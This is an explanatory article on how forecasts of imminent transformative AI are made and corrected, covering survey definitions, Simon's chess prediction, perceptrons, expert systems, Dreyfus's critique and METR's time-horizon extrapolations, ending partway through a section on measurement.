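# Forecasts of imminent transformative AI: how they are made, why errors persist and how they are corrected

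## What these forecasts claim and how they can be wrong

Forecasts of imminent transformative AI are claims that a new way of building artificial intelligence will, within a few years, produce machines that match human experts or remake the economy. Researchers have made such claims since the 1950s, and executives, investors and professional forecasters later joined them. Some of the predicted dates passed with few of the predicted results. In other cases, AI systems did things years before most forecasters expected.

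The technical approach, or paradigm, behind the claim has changed several times. One approach in the 1950s and 1960s was heuristic search, in which a program looks through possible moves or proof steps and uses rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. Perceptrons, from the same years, were simple neural networks that learned to sort inputs by adjusting numerical weights after each mistake. Expert systems, which became a business in the early 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Logic programming, the basis of Japan's Fifth Generation project, treated computing as drawing conclusions from stated facts. Deep learning, dominant since the 2010s, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In the current paradigm, developers take a language model, a deep network trained to predict text, and train it further as an agent that uses tools and carries out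 tasks with many steps.

### What is supposed to happen

*Transformative AI* is a term about effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the funder Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

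- AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI that can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs (or over half of total wages) in 2016;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

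The second alternative concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Karnofsky coined "transformative AI" to describe AI's effects, but added a test of ability when he tried to make the term checkable. He concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. AI could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but is limited in other areas.

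Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has changed. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, uses "human-level" instead of "high-level" and requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) set the highest bar in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where HLMI means that machines working without help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. They told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

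The wording of a question can shift the forecast date by decades. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues put two questions that look nearly equivalent to subsets of the same pool of researchers. One concerned HLMI, which covers every task, and the other concerned when every *occupation* could be fully automated, again counting only feasibility. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The research group AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024, and the corresponding dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

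An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years (or 56) is hard to defend, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it. Respondents may have been more cautious because they first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver. Some may have taken the question to include adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues do this in a text that language models drafted and researchers revised. They treat economic deployment as a requirement for full automation of labour, although the survey's wording rules that out.

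Dates for AGI are no more consistent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel said 2050. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about AGI in a looser sense, a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said that it already existed. The surveys asked different people and the second was small, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the definition. Sarma and colleagues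 point out that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree after they have agreed on a definition.

### The parts of a forecast

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its **milestone** is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The **date** is 2027. The **probability** is "likely"; for a larger milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, the forecast gives a 35–65% probability of arrival before 2028. The **condition** is that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The **reasons** start with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,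 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecast also uses several extrapolations, whose central dates for SAR range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A critic can dispute one part of a forecast and accept the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for instance, keeps the milestone and the year but changes the probability, which he puts a little below 50%.

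The condition is important and easy to overlook. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If companies do slow down and no SAR appears in 2027, somebody will have to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial". If it was, the forecast will have neither failed nor come true.

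Adding a condition can also raise a probability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the summary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median forecast was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the condition that AI was already outperforming human researchers on month-long projects. Quoting the 18% without that condition would more than double the superforecasters' forecast.

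Many public forecasts give little more than a date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. A definition would help, because Benaich scores his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years off. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, and adds that no universally accepted test for AGI exists.

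Behind a careful date there is a spread of probabilities, and the year that reaches the headline depends on how somebody sums the spread up. Here is an invented forecaster's view of some milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| 2036 or later, or never | 25% | 100% |

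The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. A newspaper that prints "2028" is reporting the mode, though the forecaster saw a 70% chance that the event would not have happened by the end of that year. The mode often comes before the median in AI forecasts because the event cannot happen earlier than now but may take decades or never happen, which skews the distribution toward later dates.

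The expert panel's 2050 needs similar care. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed; the median answer was 80%. The year 2050 is the median date *supposing that this happens*. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 with no supposition attached is nearer 40% than 50%. The 75% date on the same supposition is 2065, which works out at 60%. The plain median therefore lies somewhere between those two years. (Multiplying two panel medians is rough arithmetic, but it is closer than ignoring the condition.)

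### Four errors, each in two directions

The most obvious error is to predict the right event but give the wrong date. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Lifland and colleagues' forecast was probably wrong in the other direction. They now derive from METR's estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before their November post, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave under a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November 2026.

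People also mistook narrow success at chess for general success. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, quotes an account of early researchers who believed that anyone who understood great chess would have understood human thought. People later made the same mistake with language models, which by 2018 beat humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Naam makes a current version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than its benchmark results suggest.

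The reverse error is to mistake a narrow failure for a general limit, which makes the forecast too late. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, research funding for all neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. Many-layered successors to those simple networks now dominate the field.

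A forecaster may also be right about what an AI system can do but wrong about its effects. Suppose someone predicts that by 2028 an AI system will build a payment-processing site from scratch, and that firms will therefore stop hiring web developers that year. Firms could keep hiring them even if the system arrives on schedule. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) give some of the reasons in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*: real problems are more varied than test questions, developers sometimes tune models to the tests, and people need time to fit a new tool into their work. Sarma and colleagues accordingly treat capability, deployment and social change as separate stages, each with its own timetable. Effects can also come sooner than forecast. If someone expects no upheaval until AI matches people at everything, their forecast will be too late if Karnofsky's narrow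 scientific system causes upheaval first.

The fourth error, a right date reached for wrong reasons, is the hardest to catch because the forecast is scored as correct. The AI Futures Project may soon provide an example. After the *AI 2027* scenario, the group rebuilt its model, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates were moving earlier again, and in November the group was back at 2027 for SAR. If 2027 holds, the original scenario will look prescient. Whether its reasons were good is a separate question, and an awkward one, because METR now reports the early speed-up that the group had marked down. In other cases, a correct date may conceal two mistakes that cancel, such as putting capability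 growth too late and the step from capability to automated research too early, and so give no particular reason to trust the forecaster's next prediction.

### From result to correction

A forecast starts with a result, which somebody turns into a date. Its audience moves money or changes policy in response, and events or critics then correct the forecast or fail to. In November 2026 most of this took about a week. METR published its estimate on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues had derived a date of 2027 from it and were using that date to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the alarm that followed. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares to the public later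 that month, in what Scripps News said could be the largest such offering ever.

Errors in these forecasts are slow to correct. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, so almost nobody outside can check the number on which the new dates are based. Mother Jones reports that even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

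## How a working demonstration becomes a date

Herbert Simon made his chess forecast in a talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He wrote the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research applies mathematics to management, and it had done well on what Simon called well-structured problems, which a manager can put into numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of the decisions that matter to an executive are ill-structured. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, means finding the right words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon announced that researchers had begun to program computers for these problems too.

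Simon's evidence was a handful of programs, described in remarks that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another found proofs of theorems in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed counterpoint in the manner of Palestrina. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He drew four predictions for the next ten years from these programs and the speed of research. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. His largest claim was that machines would handle as wide a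 range of problems as the human mind does, which he dated only to "a visible future".

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A program does something that people thought required intelligence.
2. Researchers take that task as a fair sample of intelligence in general.
3. They judge that the remaining work is more of what they have already done.
4. They estimate how fast that work will go, and get a date.

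### What the program did

The theorem prover was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs using heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, one of them more elegantly than the book does. Simon described this as the "creative" and "intuitive" side of a scientist's work.

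The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom RAND had hired to assess its AI research, doubted it. Newell and Simon, who led that research, vigorously criticised his assessment (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) points out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using any rules of thumb. If a plain mechanical procedure does better, the proofs are weak evidence that anyone has programmed intuition.

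People also exaggerated results when they repeated them. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that was good in the opening but "not yet fully debugged". The next year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines would answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry reply from an AI researcher at MIT, objects that the program still had bugs when it lost and that Simon's own papers were careful and self-critical. Bugs may well explain the defeat, but a program that still had them did not support Scriven's claim.

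### Chess as a sample of thought

Some early researchers thought that understanding great chess meant understanding human thought. According to the history that Muehlhauser quotes, they expected a few general principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour, so that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. The historians add that someone might have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

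Using chess as a sample has another problem. A person who plays strong chess can nearly always also read a letter, cross a road and explain a joke, because people pick these abilities up anyway, but a chess program has none of them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, could do nothing but play chess. Schaeffer, a computer scientist who works on games, notes that the rules of the real world often change and the scope of its problems is almost limitless.

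Simon's chess date was thirty years too early, but correcting it would not have been enough to predict general machine intelligence. Someone in 1957 who knew that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997, and who also believed that chess held the key to thought, would have expected general machine intelligence in 1997 too.

### More of the same

A chess program that looks ahead must consider its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to each reply, and so on. If every position has *b* possible moves and the program looks *d* turns ahead, it must examine *b* to the power *d* positions. This is called combinatorial growth, and *b* is the branching factor. A typical chess position has about 35 possible moves. The table compares that with an imaginary game that has 3, and the last column is calculated using Deep Blue's speed.

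| Turns ahead | Positions, 3 moves each | Positions, 35 moves each | Time for the 35-move game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1,225 | almost none |
| 4 | 81 | 1.5 million | under 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 6,561 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.8 quadrillion | 160 days |

Looking one more turn ahead for each player multiplies the work by 1,225. The remaining work here is the same kind as before, but a forecaster who knows this still has almost no idea how much is left.

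Checkers is closer to the imaginary game, since captures are compulsory and pieces block one another. Dreyfus reports that programs could follow all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, and that Arthur Samuel's program beat a former Connecticut champion. This success was a poor guide to how soon chess would follow. Chess programmers had to prune the tree of possible moves by ignoring some branches. Alpha–beta search safely drops only the branches that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, and the work still grows exponentially with depth. Rules of thumb prune more branches but may discard the winning move.

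Machine translation stalled for a different reason. The first systems, from 1954, were mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one by one. According to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, people thought a working system was imminent because researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems. But he said these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. A bigger dictionary, for example, does not choose the right sense of an ambiguous word. Over ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research and mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

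Bar-Hillel's explanation applies well beyond translation. Researchers usually solve the easy parts of a problem first, so a forecast that extends their early rate of progress to the whole problem will be too early.

### Picking the year

Simon did not explain why the chess championship would take ten years and not thirty. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a reader of the articles about the chess program who laughed at the forecast because they "knew too much about chess". Shorter forecasts also failed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965 Dreyfus found no sign of such theorems. In 1957 another researcher had promised that a device able to read a whole printed page at a glance would be ready in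 about two years. By 1959 the best estimates were five years, and in 1963 the linguist and computer scientist Anthony Oettinger foresaw only machines that could read very uniform material such as typescript.

The mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good was more careful than most. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that such a machine would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He said the machine could then design a better one, and that an "explosion" in technology would follow.

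By 1962 his forecast was a single year, 1978, and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the human baby was the product of billions of years of evolution, but that the human form had developed only in the last million. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which nobody had yet done, and that the later stages would be more of the same. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more than the lizard-level machine, and one with the infant Newton's potential would add only a few per cent to that.

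Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Eleven years earlier his central date had been 1979, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. His ranges allow for the known steps going faster or slower than expected, but they don't seem to allow for an important step missing from his list.

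### What the early researchers did not say

People who cite this history to argue against current forecasts often quote two sentences that mean less than they seem to. One is Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found from the surrounding passage that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, because they would have the advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like today's human-level AI.

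That goes a little too far. Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is *relatively* best, so people could keep jobs even if machines could do all of them. He therefore wasn't predicting that machines would replace everyone, but he was still wrong about what they would be able to do by 1980.

The other sentence is probably not genuine, or at least is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied it at the time and wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser could not find a copy. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the moon alone, when it could barely get down a straight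 corridor. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

Minsky was still an optimist, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Not everyone shared his and Simon's optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, whose individual components do not perform simple, easily described functions. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists who answered a 1972 survey, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

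### The perceptron

The machine Shannon imagined resembles a neural network, and people were already building those. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe a split between researchers who used logic and saw intelligence as problem solving, and others who simulated neurons and saw it as learning. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, was in the second group. In July 1958 he demonstrated his perceptron as a program on an IBM computer. After about fifty trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

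A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved that no weights will work for some tasks. The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1.

- When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
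- When only one input is 1, the answer must be "yes", so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, and since *t* is not negative, it is also greater than *t*.

When both inputs are 1, the perceptron answers "yes" although it should answer "no", and more training cannot correct this. The problem never appeared with Rosenblatt's cards, because a weighted sum is enough to tell left from right.

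A network with one extra layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit in the middle layer detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and the output is "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers in 1969 had no good way to train a middle layer. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, that a 1986 paper in *Nature* contained almost all the core technical ideas of modern deep learning. The data sets and computers of the 1980s were too small to show how well those ideas worked.

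The 1958 newspaper report was wrong to predict a conscious machine from a demonstration in which a machine told two kinds of card apart, and giving up on all neural networks after 1969 was the opposite mistake.

### Expert systems

The symbolic camp had its commercial success in the early 1980s. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as sets of parts, and its program R1 checked each order, added any missing parts and worked out how they fitted together. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving DEC about $40 million a year by 1986. Two years later DEC had 40 expert systems and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

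None of this made R1 more general, because its rules about cables and cabinets were no use in a field such as medicine. To enter a new field, engineers had to interview a new set of specialists and write new rules, so building one system saved little work on the next. Rules also worked best where someone could list in advance everything that might matter, as DEC could for its own parts. A 1984 article in *Fortune* noted that expert systems could not learn or pick out patterns in confusing information, and predicted that they would improve on human experts in only a very few, very specialised applications.

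Muehlhauser concludes that the expert systems boom was mainly about useful narrow products, and most of the people selling them did not claim otherwise. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three from between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI, and all three extrapolated computer power. Japan's Fifth Generation project was more ambitious and aimed to build intelligent computers in ten years. The forecast that the expert system R1 would pay for itself was correct, but enthusiasts were wrong to imagine that pooling the rules of many medical specialists would produce a system better than any doctor.

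### Dreyfus's argument and how it held up

Dreyfus had explained in 1965 why success of this kind might not spread. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas:

- **rote association**, such as word-for-word translation;
- **simple formal tasks**, such as tic-tac-toe, checkers and easy logic, where the rules are explicit and a computer can work through enough of the possibilities;
- **complex formal tasks**, such as chess and Go, which have explicit rules but far too many possibilities;
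- **non-formal activity**, such as using ordinary language, where nobody can state in advance what is relevant.

AI had succeeded in the first two areas, and researchers assumed that the other two lay further along the same line.

Dreyfus's example of an open-ended task is betting on horses. A program could use each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, and one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Dreyfus thought people manage because they keep such facts at the edge of their attention until one becomes important. He thought they also see which features of a problem are essential, and leave ambiguities unresolved until they need an answer. He argued that a program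 made of explicit, separate steps could do none of this.

Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon. This error later became known as the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus credited to Bar-Hillel. The objection applies even if the goal is achievable, as long as the method that produced the first success might be unable to produce the last one.

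Dreyfus was right about the dates and about most of the reasons. Programs with hand-written rules did not extend from formal tasks to everyday ones. Newell spent much of his later career working on the inflexibilities that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory of mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of the 1965 report, but after reading it he judged its case against the methods of the 1960s largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

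Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Papert gleefully reports that a program beat Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press. Papert also identified the underlying mistake: Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Capacity turned out to matter enormously in chess.

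Dreyfus's broadest claim, that machines able to cope with non-formal activity could not be digital computers, has held up worst. Neural networks run on digital computers, and Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, rates them better than people at game playing, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation. The exception was problem solving, but those lecture notes date from May 2024, before developers released language models trained to reason at length. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules. On that reading much of the argument survives, since nobody writes out the rules that a neural network follows, but the report would still have misled anyone who used it in 1965 to decide what computers would never do.

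### Whether deep learning repeats the pattern

Narayanan and Kapoor think that deep learning researchers have been making much the same mistake as Simon. The field's central dogma, as they put it, is that a new kind of problem needs only new training examples, because the same general networks and training methods will work on it. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask whether recognising a face differs from predicting who will commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that the two tasks differ, and that simple statistical formulas are hard to beat in social prediction.

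They also blame the field's history. Neural network researchers were told for decades what their networks could never do, then proved the sceptics wrong, so they tend to dismiss new sceptics. Machine learning was first used mostly in advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so researchers there could treat a good benchmark score as a solution. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic, and most of the effort goes into handling the last few rare cases.

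The two authors concede that deep learning is quite general compared with earlier machine learning, and the best reply to them starts there. Moving an expert system to a new field meant writing new rules, whereas the same basic method of training deep learning systems carried over from images to speech, Go and text. With language models, even the trained system can be reused, so a single model can translate a contract, summarise a paper and write a program. Heuristic search and expert systems never became more general in this way. That is a good reason not to treat deep learning as another case of climbing a tree to reach the moon, and the essay's description of it as working well "in a limited set of domains and tasks" now looks too narrow.

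Social prediction is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because an AI system could match people across most intellectual work and still be bad at it. Much of what decides whether a person will commit a crime may be missing from the data, and human experts predict such things poorly too.

The warnings about benchmarks and professions are harder to answer. Naam's data on messy real work support the one about benchmarks. On professions, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who have never done a job are badly placed to say how automation will affect it, much as the chess player who laughed at Simon's forecast knew something about chess that Simon did not. But they decline to argue about AGI itself. They explain why researchers might believe in it for bad reasons, which is not evidence that the belief is false.

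When a method keeps succeeding at new kinds of task, it becomes more reasonable to treat those successes as a representative sample of intelligence and to expect that more work of the same kind will achieve much more. But to name a year, a forecaster also needs some measure of how far the systems have come and how fast they are improving, and Simon had neither in 1957.

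## Forecasting by extending a measured trend

In March 2025 METR published the kind of measure Simon lacked, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR plotted the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. Several forecasters have since extended the line to estimate the year in which models will reach a given horizon.

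### How METR builds a time horizon

METR keeps a fixed set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. METR then has each AI model attempt every task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

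Models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a curve, which it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) and which comes to this:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *p* is the chance that the model succeeds. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit each model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where *p* is 0.8, is *h* × 0.25^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

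METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. With β at 0.6, which is roughly right for this model, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes, so it could correctly be called a 12-hour model or a 1-hour model, depending on the success rate used. On the same curve, the model has a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task and a 17% chance of completing one that takes a working month.

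In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) complained that many people overstate the measure's precision. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an AI agent can work alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing each 12-hour task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

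The people METR timed were also new to the work. METR is therefore comparing models to a freelancer seeing a code base for the first time, and an engineer who knows the code can fix it much faster. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the horizon doubles every *D* days. The time *T* until it grows from its present length, *H*₀, to the length that some milestone requires, *H*∗, is

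*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*∗/*H*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. If the milestone requires tasks that take a working month (167 hours) and the horizon is 12 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. METR's January 2026 figures include three doubling times, which differ in how far back the measured trend starts. The last column of the table uses a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away.

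| Measured since | Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | 654 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | 965 days |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 days | 1,450 days |

Extending the trend from February 2026 gives a month-long horizon in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, and a year-long horizon between late 2027 and early 2030.

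An error in the present horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true figure is 6 hours and not 12, the forecaster has to add one doubling, which takes three months at the fastest rate. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it applies to every doubling. The required horizon falls between the two in importance, but it has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that an AI able to do month-long programming tasks could replace a programmer.

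*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecast that soon looked much too slow. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with a horizon of 12 hours.

The faster rate seems to be real. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four, including METR's horizon, apparently because of models trained to reason at length. Two separate straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fitted best. This makes forecasting harder, because the steeper line has fewer data points and extending it assumes that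 the rate won't change again in either direction.

One wrong growth rate can ruin a forecast even if its other inputs are accurate. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of older forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson made by extending trends in computing. Both were close on company spending and on how much computation a dollar would buy. But they expected better algorithms to add 30% a year, and according to the review the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the starting value by 3.7, while growth of 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition benchmark.

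### How firm the measurements are

METR found a mistake in its curve fitting after it published those doubling times. An extra term in the calculation penalised steep curves, so every model's curve came out slightly too flat. METR removed the term on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, or about a month at the fastest rate. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

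Other reasonable choices would change the estimate further. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

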